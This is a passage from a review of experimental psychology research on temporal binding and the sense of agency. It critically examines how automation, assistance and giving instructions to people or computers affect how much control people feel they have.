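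Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that regression to the mean had hidden a real difference in Suzuki and colleagues' experiment. When people are unsure how long an interval lasted, their estimates drift towards the average of recent intervals, so short intervals seem too long and long ones too short, which can mask binding. The original estimates showed this pattern, so Wiesing and Zimmermann first repeated the experiment with the 200, 400 and 800 ms intervals in separate blocks, which should reduce the uncertainty. They then ran it with the intervals mixed, as in the original, and finally with each participant's own recorded hand movements, which they had replaced with a standard set in the first two experiments. Each experiment had 26 participants. The table shows the average estimates in milliseconds.

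| Experiment | Own press | Recorded hand | No hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals in blocks | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Intervals mixed | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Intervals mixed, own recordings | 378 | 410 | 411 |

Three attempts to replicate Suzuki and colleagues' result failed, including one that followed the original procedure closely. In all three, people gave shorter estimates for their own presses than for the recorded hand, by 64, 36 and 32 ms.

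But regression to the mean does not explain why. Wiesing and Zimmermann measured regression by how steeply estimates rose with the actual interval. A slope of 1 would mean no regression, and 0 would mean people gave the same answer for every interval. The slope was 0.49 with blocked intervals and 0.57 with mixed ones, so blocking had not reduced the regression. The difference between pressing and watching also appeared without blocking. Wiesing and Zimmermann accept this and tentatively suggest instead that the original team's hand-tracking device was less precise, which could have weakened binding whenever a hand was visible.

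They conclude that intention rather than causality produces binding. But their design does not separate intention from movement, because the people who watched the recorded hand sat still. Kong and colleagues separated the two and found that passive movement shortened estimates as much as voluntary movement. Both sets of results would make sense if binding depends partly on moving, or on the sensations it brings, and little on intending to move.

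### The same action with and without a feeling of agency

Gutzeit and colleagues tried to change people's sense of agency while keeping the movement the same. Participants saw four small pictures on a screen, two that stayed white and two that kept changing colour at random. In the agency condition, participants pressed a key for one of the white pictures, and it turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 ms later. In the comparison condition, they pressed a key for one of the flickering pictures, and after the same delay both flickering pictures changed colour one last time. The key press caused this final change, but it looked like the earlier ones. Participants reproduced the interval between the key press and the colour change by holding down the space bar, and sometimes rated how responsible they felt for the change.

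The 40 participants rated their responsibility at 79 percent in the agency condition and 26 percent in the comparison condition. Yet they underestimated the interval by 131 ms in the agency condition and 143 ms in the comparison condition, a difference well within chance and opposite to the expected direction. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference over the expected effect by about 7 to 1. An earlier experiment by the same team shows that the task could detect binding. Its comparison condition involved no key press, and 40 other people underestimated the interval by 149 ms after acting and 79 ms after watching.

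This is difficult for the agency account to explain, but it does not refute it. Participants' answers about responsibility were judgements of agency, while defenders of binding say that binding measures the feeling of agency. Participants did cause the last colour change, and the flickering always stopped after they pressed, so they may have registered the regularity at some level without reporting it. Gutzeit and colleagues reply that the random changes and varying delays made the connection unrecognisable. They also found no difference in binding between the conditions among the quarter of participants with the lowest ratings in the comparison condition, who averaged 5 percent there and 90 percent in the agency condition. This is weak evidence, because the group had only ten people.

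The experiment is also a problem for Buehner's view, because people who did not think they had caused the colour change still bound it to their key press. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people compress the time between any two events they group together, for instance because both belong to the same trial. In *Temporal binding, causation and agency*, Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020) offer a more conciliatory view, in which agency is a special case of causation. The sense of agency could then affect binding even though binding also occurs without it.

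### Binding as an inference about causes

*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) proposed a mathematical model of how beliefs about causes could change perceived times. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (Tanaka, 2024) tested versions of that model on individual people.

The brain receives a noisy signal of when the action happened, τ_A, and another of when the tone happened, τ_T, with variances σ_A² and σ_T². It also has an expectation that an action and its effect are μ milliseconds apart, with variance σ_μ². If it takes the two events to be unrelated, it leaves both times as they are. If it takes the action to have caused the tone, it adjusts them towards the expected interval:

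- perceived action time = τ_A + (σ_A² / σ²)(τ_T − τ_A − μ)
- perceived tone time = τ_T − (σ_T² / σ²)(τ_T − τ_A − μ)

Here σ² is the sum of the three variances. The noisier signal moves further, as in cue integration.

Suppose the signals are 250 ms apart and the person expects her actions to have immediate effects, so μ = 0. Let the standard deviations be 60 ms for the action, 80 ms for the tone and 10 ms for the expected interval. Then σ² = 3,600 + 6,400 + 100 = 10,100. The perceived time of the action moves later by (3,600 / 10,100) × 250 ≈ 89 ms, and that of the tone moves earlier by about 158 ms, so the perceived interval is almost zero. But a gap of 250 ms is evidence that the events are unrelated. If she treats them as cause and effect on only a fifth of trials, the average binding is 0.2 × 247 ≈ 50 ms, close to the binding found in experiments with key presses. If she expected an interval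 longer than 250 ms, the same equations would make the perceived interval longer than the real one, which is how the model accounts for the twitches in Haggard and colleagues' experiment.

Tanaka had 76 people do the clock task online, with delays of 0, 250 or 500 ms, and compared twelve models. Versions of the causal model best fitted the answers of 56 people. A model in which people always combine the two events was not the best fit for anyone. The group estimates put the expected interval close to zero, so people seem to expect their actions to have immediate effects.

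For another 15 people, the best model assumed that they sometimes reported the time of the wrong event. Over all participants, this happened on an estimated 4 percent of trials. With a 250 ms delay, such mistakes would make the average reported time of the action 10 ms later and of the tone 10 ms earlier, producing 20 ms of apparent binding with no change in perception. That is almost half the binding that Coyle and colleagues measured with the key. Tanaka thinks that the mistakes inflate binding but don't account for all of it.

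If the causal model is right, a binding score depends on how strongly a person believes that the action caused the outcome, what delay she expects and how precisely she perceives each event. Only the causal belief is close to a sense of agency. Arm taps might produce more binding than key presses simply because people judge the timing of taps less precisely, which makes a 250 ms gap weaker evidence that the tap and the tone are unrelated. Nobody has tested this explanation.

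The model is also harder to refute because it allows binding to rise or fall as the delay grows. A longer delay gives the events further to move but makes a causal link less plausible. Experiments have found both increases and decreases. In Tanaka's data, binding was greatest at 500 ms, whereas Haggard and colleagues found in a second experiment that the shift of the tone shrank from 97 ms at a delay of 250 ms to 11 ms at a delay of 650 ms. Tanaka did not include involuntary movements, so his results do not show whether intention affects binding beyond the effect of causal belief. The model also uses a single process for both components of binding, although he cites evidence that people with strong action binding do not tend to have strong outcome binding.

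### Does binding predict what people say?

Even if nobody knows how binding arises, it could be useful if it predicted how much control people feel. In *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) first repeated the arm-tapping experiment and added a laptop touchpad. Like an arm, a touchpad needs only a tap, whereas a key has to be pressed down, so they could test whether tapping explained the difference between the arm and the key. Tapping did not explain it, since the 21 people in the analysis averaged 96 ms of binding with the arm, 54 ms with the key and 41 ms with the touchpad.

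Then 42 people used the same three inputs to shoot at flying saucers in a simple game, and answered three questions about how much control they had felt. They rated the arm higher than the touchpad on all three, as binding would predict. But ratings for the arm and the key did not differ significantly on two questions, and the key scored higher on the third, about the degree of control. People also played better with the key, hitting 96 percent of targets compared with 92 percent with the arm, and those who hit more targets tended to report a higher degree of control.

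Bergström and colleagues infer that binding corresponds to felt control, but differences in performance can hide the connection. That is possible, but their evidence is two comparisons between devices, only one of which went as predicted. Binding and ratings also came from separate experiments, so it is unknown whether the people with the most binding felt the most control.

Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, took both kinds of measure from the same people. Participants either triggered tones with a key or listened to tones from a computer. They showed temporal binding and perceived their own tones as less intense, which is another common implicit measure of agency. The two effects did not correlate with each other or with ratings of agency. Unreliable measures can conceal a real correlation, and *Arousal, interindividual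 differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* notes that interval estimation may be less reliable than the clock method. Still, if both implicit measures reflected the same feeling of agency, one would expect some correlation between them.

Experiments that change both explicit ratings of agency and intentional binding suggest that the two measures draw on different information. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, had people control a virtual hand. In a pilot study, greater consistency between their movements and the hand's increased both ratings and binding. In the main experiments, consistency was either 100 or 0 percent in the first phase and 50 percent in the second. When a short break separated the phases, both measures in the second phase were higher after 0 percent consistency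 than after 100 percent. Without the break, this effect reversed in the ratings but not in binding. Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, also found that implicit and explicit measures gave different results in a task where actions caused outcomes only some of the time.

Defenders of binding can accept all this, because they regard the feeling and the judgement of agency as different things. But if a mismatch with ratings is not evidence against binding, a match is only weak evidence for it. Defenders then have to show that binding depends on whether an action is voluntary when everything else is equal. Kirsch and colleagues and Kong and colleagues made that comparison and found no difference.

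### Using a binding result

A difference in binding between two conditions is evidence that people perceive the timing of events differently in them. To attribute the difference to agency, a researcher would need both conditions to have similar movements, the same number of events, and outcomes that people can predict and time equally well. The comparison between arm and key meets most of these requirements, so it is more informative than a comparison between acting and only listening. It is still unclear whether people felt more agency with the arm or just timed the events less precisely.

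The size of the difference also has no fixed meaning. Nobody has shown that 109 ms reflects two and a half times as much agency as 43 ms, or that an absence of binding means an absence of agency. When binding falls as a machine takes over more of a task, the person may feel less agency, but she may also be moving less or finding the outcome harder to predict. When binding and ratings move in opposite directions, as they did with the online artificial partner, researchers have no good reason to treat binding as the more accurate measure of what the person felt.

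## What happens to the sense of agency when a machine does part of the task?

Experiments on binding usually compare a person who acts with one who does not. Automation often falls between these cases, because the machine does some steps of a task and the person does the rest. Researchers have found that when a task consists of separate steps, people tend to feel less agency with each step the machine takes over. But when people steer something continuously, help that improves their performance can make them feel more in control, even though their own movements matter less.

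### An autopilot that takes over one step at a time

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) studied 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft. Each supervised a simulated plane on a fixed route. When another aircraft, marked by a red circle, appeared on the route, the plane needed a new heading. Changing the heading took three steps: choosing the new one, dialling it in with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the press. After a further 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict.

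The system always detected the conflict. The experimenters varied who did the rest.

| Level of automation | Choosing the heading | Dialling it in | Engaging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and implementation | System | System | Person |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

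Each person completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After every trial they estimated the time between pressing the button and seeing the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. Under full automation they pressed nothing, so they estimated the time from the green light and its sound to the message instead. After each level they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no involvement) to 3 (strong involvement).

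The ratings fell and the estimated intervals grew longer with each increase in automation. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer estimates as weaker binding and therefore less agency. This interpretation assumes that binding measures agency.

The comparison among the three lower levels is the most informative, because participants at all three pressed the same button and waited the same time for the same kind of message. Only what they had done before the press differed. Berberian and colleagues infer that choosing and preparing an action add to the sense of agency over its outcome. But someone who has just worked out a heading and dialled it in may pay less attention to the passing time, and so underestimate it without feeling any more agency. Full automation is even harder to compare with the other levels, because participants watched instead of acting and timed a different event.

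At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, the level of automation did not significantly affect the estimates. This is surprising because binding in simpler tasks is often strongest at short delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that people expect a complex system to take a while to respond. They compare this with rats, which learn best to avoid a food when illness follows it after a delay typical of digestion. The effect may instead have been too small to detect at the shortest delay. If automation lengthened every estimate by 10 percent, the difference would be 225 milliseconds at the longest delay but 75 at the shortest, and each person gave only three estimates per delay at each level.

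For each person, Berberian and colleagues correlated the average interval estimates at the four levels of automation with the four ratings. The mean correlation was −0.84, so the longer the interval seemed, the less the person felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. They take this as support for using binding to measure agency. But each correlation rests on four points, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. The lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 10, for example, correlate at 0.89. The correlation therefore adds little to the finding that both measures changed with automation. It does not show that the people with the most binding gave the highest ratings, or that the two measures would change together if the level of automation stayed the same.

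In their driving review, Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate their sense of agency differently in each, even if it is the same in all of them. Participants in the autopilot experiment knew which steps they had performed, and may have based their ratings partly on the number of those steps rather than on how much agency they felt.

It is also unclear how much the ratings differed from actual control. Up to the third level, the aircraft changed course only if participants pressed the button, but at the third level they no longer set the heading. The question about causing "the manoeuvre" did not distinguish between starting the turn and setting the heading, so a lower rating could accurately reflect the loss of control over the heading.

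### Prompts and mental workload

A machine can affect binding without taking over any of the physical work. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, ran an online experiment with 180 people in three groups. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, producing a tone 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds later. A second group pressed the key after an alert from the computer. In the third, the computer triggered the tone. Participants then reproduced the interval before the tone by pressing the space bar twice.

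When reproducing an interval, people who acted freely made it 29 milliseconds too short on average, those who acted after an alert made it 31 milliseconds too long, and those who did not act made it 84 milliseconds too long. Prompting people therefore seems to have weakened binding even though they still pressed the key. But the alert was another event close to the press, and Zanatto and colleagues suggest that, at short delays, people may have perceived the tone as a consequence of the alert.

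The experiment also tested mental workload, which matters because people who work with automated systems often do something else at the same time. Participants had to remember either two or eight letters during each trial. The heavier load made a difference only in the group that received alerts, whose average error rose from 2 to 61 milliseconds. If remembering more letters had distorted people's sense of time, it should have affected all three groups. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that the memory task competed with the key press for limited mental resources.

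This does not explain why the load had no effect on people who pressed the key freely. In 2016, Howard and colleagues had used shorter delays and found that mental load weakened binding when people acted by themselves but not when a computer acted. Zanatto and colleagues think their own longer delays hid the effect. Until someone tests all three conditions with both ranges of delay, it is uncertain whether workload matters more when people share a task with a machine.

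### A pointer drawn towards its target

Coyle and colleagues studied help with a movement that the person had chosen. In their second experiment, 24 people moved a mouse pointer from the middle of the screen to a target of their choice on the left or right. Hitting the target caused a beep, and they estimated the delay between the hit and the beep. Whenever the mouse moved, the program shifted the pointer a little further towards the nearest target, as if by gravity. The pull was absent, mild, medium or high. At the high setting, the pointer flew to the target once it had left the starting area, even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

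People underestimated the delay by an average of 16.8 milliseconds with no help and 16.3 with mild help. They overestimated it by an average of 9.9 milliseconds with medium help and 4.5 with high help. Only the change from mild to medium was statistically significant. Coyle and colleagues concluded that there may be a tipping point, up to which a computer can help people without weakening their sense of agency. They had expected agency to decline gradually as help increased.

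The evidence for a tipping point is thin. The overall difference between the four settings only just reached significance, and estimates differed from those made without help slightly more at medium help than at high help. The experimenters did not ask people to rate their control, only whether they had noticed any problems, and the answers suggested that people were aware even of mild help. If so, people can notice that a machine is helping them without any loss of binding.

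People always controlled which target they hit, because the pointer went to the target they moved towards, but they lost control over the pointer's path and speed. If weaker binding does reflect less agency here, people felt less agency over an outcome they still chose.

Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm UIs*, also found that more assistance lowered users' sense of agency, whether the task was easy or difficult. In three experiments with interfaces made up of many small robots, they compared nine levels of assistance, which differed in how autonomously the system acted and how the robots coordinated. How predictable the robots were affected users' sense of agency only with the least assistance. This may be because users who still cause most of the movement can compare what they see with their own commands, while users who do very little have few expectations for the robots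 to violate.

### Steering with hidden help

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found that help could raise felt control. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage, which was the level of automation. If a is that percentage written as a fraction, then

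cursor position = (1 − a) × joystick position + a × position of the centre.

Suppose the joystick alone would have put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre. At 33 percent automation, the cursor appeared 67 pixels away, and at 90 percent only 10. By the same equation, the person's actual control over the cursor also shrank, so a joystick movement had a tenth of its unaided effect at 90 percent automation and no effect at 100 percent.

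After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they felt they had over the cursor and how well they had performed. The first experiment compared manual control with 33, 66 and 100 percent automation, and with two settings in which the computer enlarged participants' errors. The second compared manual control with 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 percent automation.

Ueda and colleagues summarise their results by saying that automation raised the sense of agency until it exceeded 90 percent. The individual comparisons are less favourable to automation:

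| Level of automation | Felt control compared with manual control |
|---|---|
| 33 percent | Higher |
| 66, 80, 85 and 90 percent | No significant difference |
| 95 and 100 percent | Lower |

People rated their performance higher than under manual control at every level of help. At 90 percent help, they had a tenth of their original control over the cursor but did not rate their control significantly lower. A study of this size could have missed a small drop in these ratings, but the drop in actual control was very large.

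The experimenters concealed the help by not mentioning it and by hiding the cursor for the first five seconds, so that nobody would see it move before the joystick did. To keep people steering, they also made the cursor disappear if the joystick stayed still for more than a second. Even so, the help became easier to notice at the highest levels of automation. Participants' steering strayed further from the bar as automation increased, while the cursor stayed close to the centre. In a later analysis of the second experiment, ratings of control were lower where this gap between joystick and cursor was larger.

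Ueda and colleagues explain the results by cue integration. At low levels of automation, the mismatch between hand and cursor was too small to be informative, so people relied on how well they were doing. At 95 percent automation, the mismatch was large enough to outweigh their success. If this is right, felt control should drop at a higher level of automation for equipment that responds slowly, such as a tanker, because its users cannot easily tell whether it is following their commands. Ueda and colleagues did not test this prediction, but it is testable.

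The dot game described earlier supports the same conclusion, although its program blocked commands instead of correcting positions. The program discarded 32 percent of key presses when the dot responded after 100 milliseconds, 44 percent at 400 milliseconds and 50 percent at 700. Help raised players' sense of control only at 400 and 700 milliseconds, the delays at which the program discarded the most key presses. In a statistical model of the results, Wen and colleagues found that help affected the ratings only through its effect on performance.

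However, success did not fully make up for a slow response. With help and a 400-millisecond delay, players did about as well as, or better than, they did with a 100-millisecond delay and no help, but they still rated their control lower.

### Why success raises ratings of control

The model of the dot game cannot prove that doing well made people feel in control, because the experimenters did not vary success separately from help. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) did so in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*. Their participants steered a dot past obstacles to a square that changed unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded if the square was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue. They therefore did almost the same things in successful and failed trials, yet they reported more control over the dot when they succeeded.

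People can feel more in control when they succeed, even if they know they did not earn the success. Wen and colleagues cite a study by Metcalfe and Greene in which people played a computer game that involved catching falling letters. Players judged that they had more control when their scores were higher, even when the game counted near misses as catches and they knew that outside factors had helped them.

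One explanation is that people compare what happened with what they wanted, and give little weight to whether their movements would have produced it. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, tested this by having people aim at areas on a screen and altering the result they saw. The sense of agency depended only on whether the visible result matched the goal, even if the movement would not have achieved it. If so, people should feel as much agency when a machine turns a bad aim into a hit as when they aim well themselves. But this cannot be the whole explanation for continuous steering. In the joystick experiments, the cursor matched the goal best under full automation, yet people felt less control than they did without help.

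People answering questions about control may also fail to separate control over an action from control over its result. Saad, McCurry and Trafton (2024), in *Action and outcome predictability impact sense of agency*, had 43 people drag groceries into a virtual shopping cart. In one condition, everything worked. In another, the item sometimes slipped back once or twice before it went in. In a third, dragging worked at the first attempt but a different item ended up in the cart. Participants rated their control over the action, over which item went into the cart and over the whole shopping trip.

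All three ratings were highest when everything worked, lower when dragging failed and lowest when the wrong item appeared. People felt they had least control over the action when the wrong item appeared, even though dragging had gone smoothly. To check that people were not just giving similar answers to similar questions, Saad and colleagues asked three new groups one of the questions each, and found the same pattern.

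This suggests that ratings of control partly reflect whether people got what they wanted. The test is imperfect, because the question about the action mentioned "putting the item in the cart", which some people may have taken to mean the item they had chosen. Getting the wrong item was also a more lasting disappointment than a failed drag, since people whose drag failed eventually got their item.

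Success may matter most because it gives people less reason to examine their own contribution. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* describes an experiment in which people who reached their goal rated their agency without regard to how well they had moved. Those who missed it relied more on how well what they saw matched their movements. Giersiepen likewise found, in a continuous movement task, that bad outcomes lowered ratings of agency more than good ones raised them. If these results apply to automation, a machine that prevents failures also removes occasions when people would check how much they were contributing.

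There is some evidence that successful help makes other problems less noticeable. In *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2017) used the dot game again, with delays of up to 480 milliseconds, and asked players whether the dot had responded late. At the longest delay, players noticed the lateness less often when the program discarded their wrong turns.

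In a second experiment, other people steered the dot without a target while the program discarded 32 percent of their commands at random. They reported delays more often than when the dot obeyed every command, even in trials where it responded at once. The contrast suggests that discarding commands disturbs people less when it helps them reach a goal. But the two experiments also differed in which commands the program discarded, and random losses may look more like delays than blocked mistakes do.

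### Help at the wheel

In the simulator experiment that Wen and colleagues review, assistance reduced drivers' felt control, whereas it increased players' felt control in the dot game, even though both tasks involve continuous steering with a goal. This may be because drivers noticed the system's interventions. Another possible reason is that most drivers can stay in their lane without help, so assistance gives them little extra success, as in the dot game at 100 milliseconds.

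The way a system helps also seems to affect the sense of agency. Wen and colleagues describe a study in which people operated a construction machine by remote control. When a system combined the operator's path with an ideal path, operators performed better and felt about as much agency as under manual control. When another system helped the machine reach the goal without following the operator's path as closely, their sense of agency fell sharply. Wen and colleagues suggest that the second system gave operators poor feedback about their immediate movements. By that reasoning, a car that makes small adjustments to a driver's steering should reduce her sense of agency less than one that takes the same bend along its own path.

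Other driving studies offer only indirect evidence. Drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than drivers controlling their own speed, and the difference was larger in older people. In another study, the link between where drivers looked and how they steered weakened as automation increased. Wen and colleagues connect such findings with a loss of agency. But drivers who have not been using the pedals may brake late because they are not ready to move, however much in control they feel.

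Better evidence is difficult to collect on the road. Measuring binding requires a delay between an action and its effect, and adding one to a car's steering would disturb the driving. Asking for ratings during a drive also interrupts the driving, so researchers usually have to wait until the end, when people can give only an overall impression.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

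| Experiment | What the machine did | Did people know? | Measure | Agency with more help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues, autopilot | Chose, dialled in and finally engaged the heading | Yes | Ratings and time estimates | Lower at each level |
| Zanatto and colleagues, key and tone | Prompted the key press, then replaced it | Yes | Reproduced intervals | Lower at each level |
| Coyle and colleagues, pointer | Pulled the pointer towards the target | Apparently | Time estimates | Unchanged with mild help, then lower |
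| Ueda and colleagues, joystick | Reduced tracking errors | Not told | Ratings | Higher at 33 percent, lower from 95 percent |
| Wen and colleagues, dot game | Blocked wrong turns | One of 17 noticed the pattern | Ratings | Higher at long delays |

The type of task explains part of the difference. A person who keeps moving a joystick sees results that more or less follow her hand, and she can see herself doing well. In the autopilot task, each step the system took over left participants with less to do. Berberian and colleagues did not report how often manoeuvres succeeded at each level of automation, so it is unknown whether participants succeeded more often with automation, which could have offset this loss. But continuous steering alone does not protect the feeling of control, as the driving simulator shows.

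The effect also depends on which step the machine takes over. In the joystick and dot tasks, people decided where to go and the computer corrected how they got there. The autopilot took over the decision first, and ratings fell even though people still dialled in the heading and engaged the autopilot. Sidarus and colleagues found that people judged their agency lower when an action was harder to select. A system that chooses the heading removes that difficulty but also removes the choice, and in the autopilot task the net effect was a lower sense of agency.

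The machine can also weaken the sense of agency by carrying out the person's choice in an unexpected way. In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016) taught participants which of two tones followed each of two finger movements. Later, the participants' movement made a robot hand move either the same finger or a different one before a tone sounded. Binding was stronger for the expected tone than for the other tone, but only when the robot hand had moved the matching finger. An expected result may therefore add less to the sense of agency when the machine's movement doesn't match the person's.

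Felt control seems to depend less on whether people know about the help than on whether they can see it overriding them. Players who knew the dot game was helping them still felt more in control with help, and people noticed the mild pull on the pointer but their binding did not measurably fall. Felt control did fall when the cursor stayed on the bar while the joystick wandered, and when the car steered back after drifting. In both cases people could see a movement they had not made.

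The results may also depend on how agency was measured. Every clear increase in these experiments comes from ratings, which are affected by success, while the pointer and key-press experiments used only time estimates. The difference in measures cannot explain the autopilot results, because both measures showed a decline there. But none of these experiments measured binding in a task where help raised the ratings, so it is unknown whether binding would also have increased.

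An experiment with the joystick could distinguish between these explanations. The computer would either correct the person's tracking or choose which of two bars to follow, with equally good results, and the experimenters would tell only half the participants about the help. If losing the decision lowers the sense of agency, ratings should fall when the computer chooses the bar, even among people who track it perfectly. If people judge their control mainly by success, who chooses the bar should make little difference to their ratings.

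## Do people feel agency when they instruct a machine or share a task with one?

In the autopilot and joystick experiments, people usually did part of the task themselves. But someone who gives an instruction may do nothing more, and when someone shares a task with a machine, the machine may act first. Psychologists studied both situations between people before replacing one person with a computer. People who give a specific order mostly say that they caused the result, but measurements of temporal binding often don't match these reports.

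### Orders between people

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, seated two people side by side, each with one key. The leader pressed her key whenever she liked, and a tone sounded 100 to 600 milliseconds later. The follower pressed the other key as soon as she could after hearing the tone. In a second experiment, the follower's press also caused a tone. Leaders and followers both estimated the intervals between these events.

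Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the time from the leader's press to the first tone and from that tone to the follower's press. Pfister and colleagues infer that leaders felt agency over the follower's action. Leaders and followers gave similar estimates for the time from the follower's press to the final tone, which they interpret as a lack of binding in both groups. They suggest that the final tone may have come too late, or after too many other events, for leaders to feel that they had caused it.

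Comparing two people does not show which of them accounts for a difference between them. In the first experiment, participants underestimated every interval except when followers judged their own reaction times. Leaders may therefore have given shorter estimates than followers because of how people judge intervals when reacting at speed, more than because of agency over another person. The similar estimates for the final tone are also consistent with both people showing binding.

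In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) studied orders that had real consequences. Women took part in groups of three, taking turns as commander, agent and "victim". The agent could press a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05, or a key that did neither. A tone followed either press. In one condition, the agent decided and the commander watched. In the other, the commander told the agent which key to press, and both earned money for each shock.

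Agents' estimates of the time between press and tone rose from 437 milliseconds when they chose freely to 487 when they followed orders. Giving the orders did not shorten commanders' estimates, which averaged 477 milliseconds, compared with 475 when they only watched. Caspar and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency does not pass from the person who obeys to the person who commands. Yet commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5 percent, not reliably below the 89 percent of agents who chose freely. The researchers suspect that commanders reported what they knew they ought to feel. The ratings could also be correct, since the commander did decide whether the victim received a shock.

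In a second experiment, Caspar and colleagues had commanders send orders by pressing a key and varied how much the commander's choice affected what the agent did. Commanders rated their responsibility at 90 percent when the agent had to obey and at 42 percent when the agent could ignore the order. In another condition, the agent had to obey an order that the computer picked at random, regardless of which key the commander pressed. Commanders knew this and still rated their responsibility at 64 percent. Their estimates of the time between their key press and the tone did not differ between conditions, though these intervals were long and variable because they included the agent's reaction time.

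With random orders, the commander's choice did not affect whether the victim received a shock. Agents who were free to ignore the order went against it on 32 percent of trials, rather than the roughly 50 percent expected if they had taken no notice of it, so the commander's choice probably had some influence on them. Yet commanders claimed more responsibility when the orders were random. They may have been counting their wish to give a shock, or the money they earned from it, which they did not earn when the agent was free. Or they may have felt less responsible when another person had made the decision.

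This last possibility is an example of diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible because someone else acted or could have acted. A machine might take away less of the responsibility than a person does. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having commanders send their orders either to a person or to a simple robot that pressed the button. In a brain-scanning study, commanders rated their responsibility at 81 percent with the person and 82 percent with the robot. In a second study, of 48 people, the figures were 76 and 86 percent. Participants who only passed on the experimenter's orders to a human rated theirs at about 56 percent in both studies. Time estimates, usable for only 28 people in the second study, did not differ between the conditions. People therefore seem to accept at least as much responsibility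 when a machine carries out their orders as when a person does, though only one of the studies found that they accept more.

### Instructing a computer

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, replaced the follower in Pfister's experiment with a computer. In their first experiment, which analyzed data from 35 people, a key press caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. People chose the direction when they pressed an arrow key, and the computer picked one at random when they pressed the space bar.

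On each trial, participants estimated one of the three intervals. After a correction for interval length, their estimates were too short from press to beep, about right from beep to voice, and too long from voice to movement. Whether they had chosen the direction made no difference.

In the first experiment, the beep made the exchange indirect, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. Didion and colleagues removed the beep in the second experiment and replaced the square with a ghost that won or lost ten points by moving left or right. The analysis included 47 people. Their corrected estimates of the interval from press to voice were 42 milliseconds too short. Their estimates of the interval from voice to movement were 31 milliseconds too long, which did not differ significantly from zero. After a run of 18 trials, participants also rated how much they had caused the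 ghost's movement, from 0 to 4. They mostly gave high ratings when they had picked the direction and low ones when they had pressed the space bar.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's immediate response but not over the final outcome, and that they judged themselves to be the cause of that outcome only when they reflected on it.

The method of correction weakens the claim about the final outcome. The length of an interval strongly affects how far people misjudge it, so Didion and colleagues, like Pfister and colleagues before them, fitted a straight line to the errors:

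error = a + b × interval length + e

They then analysed the residual e, the part of each error that the length does not explain. A least-squares fit makes the residuals average zero over all the trials, so if they are negative for one interval, they must be positive elsewhere, whatever people perceived.

Suppose someone underestimates the time from press to voice by 120 milliseconds and the time from voice to movement by 40, and the two intervals are equally long on average. Both intervals seem shorter to her than they are. But subtracting her average error of −80 leaves −40 and +40, so the second interval appears to show no binding. Didion and colleagues found similar averages, −42 and +31. They mention that the uncorrected errors showed a similar pattern, but that could mean only that the intervals ranked in the same order. Their results show that binding was weaker for the ghost's movement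 than for the voice, but not whether it was absent. Pfister and colleagues' main comparison did not have this problem, because they compared leaders with followers on the same interval and did not need to know which value meant no binding.

Uncorrected errors would not settle the matter either, because Didion and colleagues had no comparison condition in which the computer started the sequence by itself. The last interval also began with the computer's voice, not with the person's key press. How closely people link the voice to the ghost's movement may differ from how closely they link their own instruction to it. Caspar and colleagues came nearer to measuring the link with a person's own instruction when they had commanders time the whole interval from their own key press to the tone.

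The judgements are easier to interpret. Pressing the space bar made the ghost move but didn't decide which way. People seem to have taken the question to be about direction, and if so, their answers were accurate. Their ratings with the space bar were low whether the ghost won or lost points, so they weren't just taking credit for success. Success did raise ratings of control in the dot games, but there it was hard to tell which movements were the player's, whereas in the ghost game it was obvious who had chosen the direction.

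### Sharing a task with a machine

When people share a task with a machine, either of them may act and neither instructs the other. In *Working with an online artificial partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss had people stop a growing circle by pressing the space bar. People lost points on every trial. They lost fewer the longer they waited, but the most if the circle turned red before anyone stopped it. In some blocks they played alone, and in others they just watched the circle stop by itself. In the rest they played with "Bobby", a smiling face that they knew to be a virtual partner and that could also stop the circle. Bobby acted on 30 percent of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80 percent of its maximum size.

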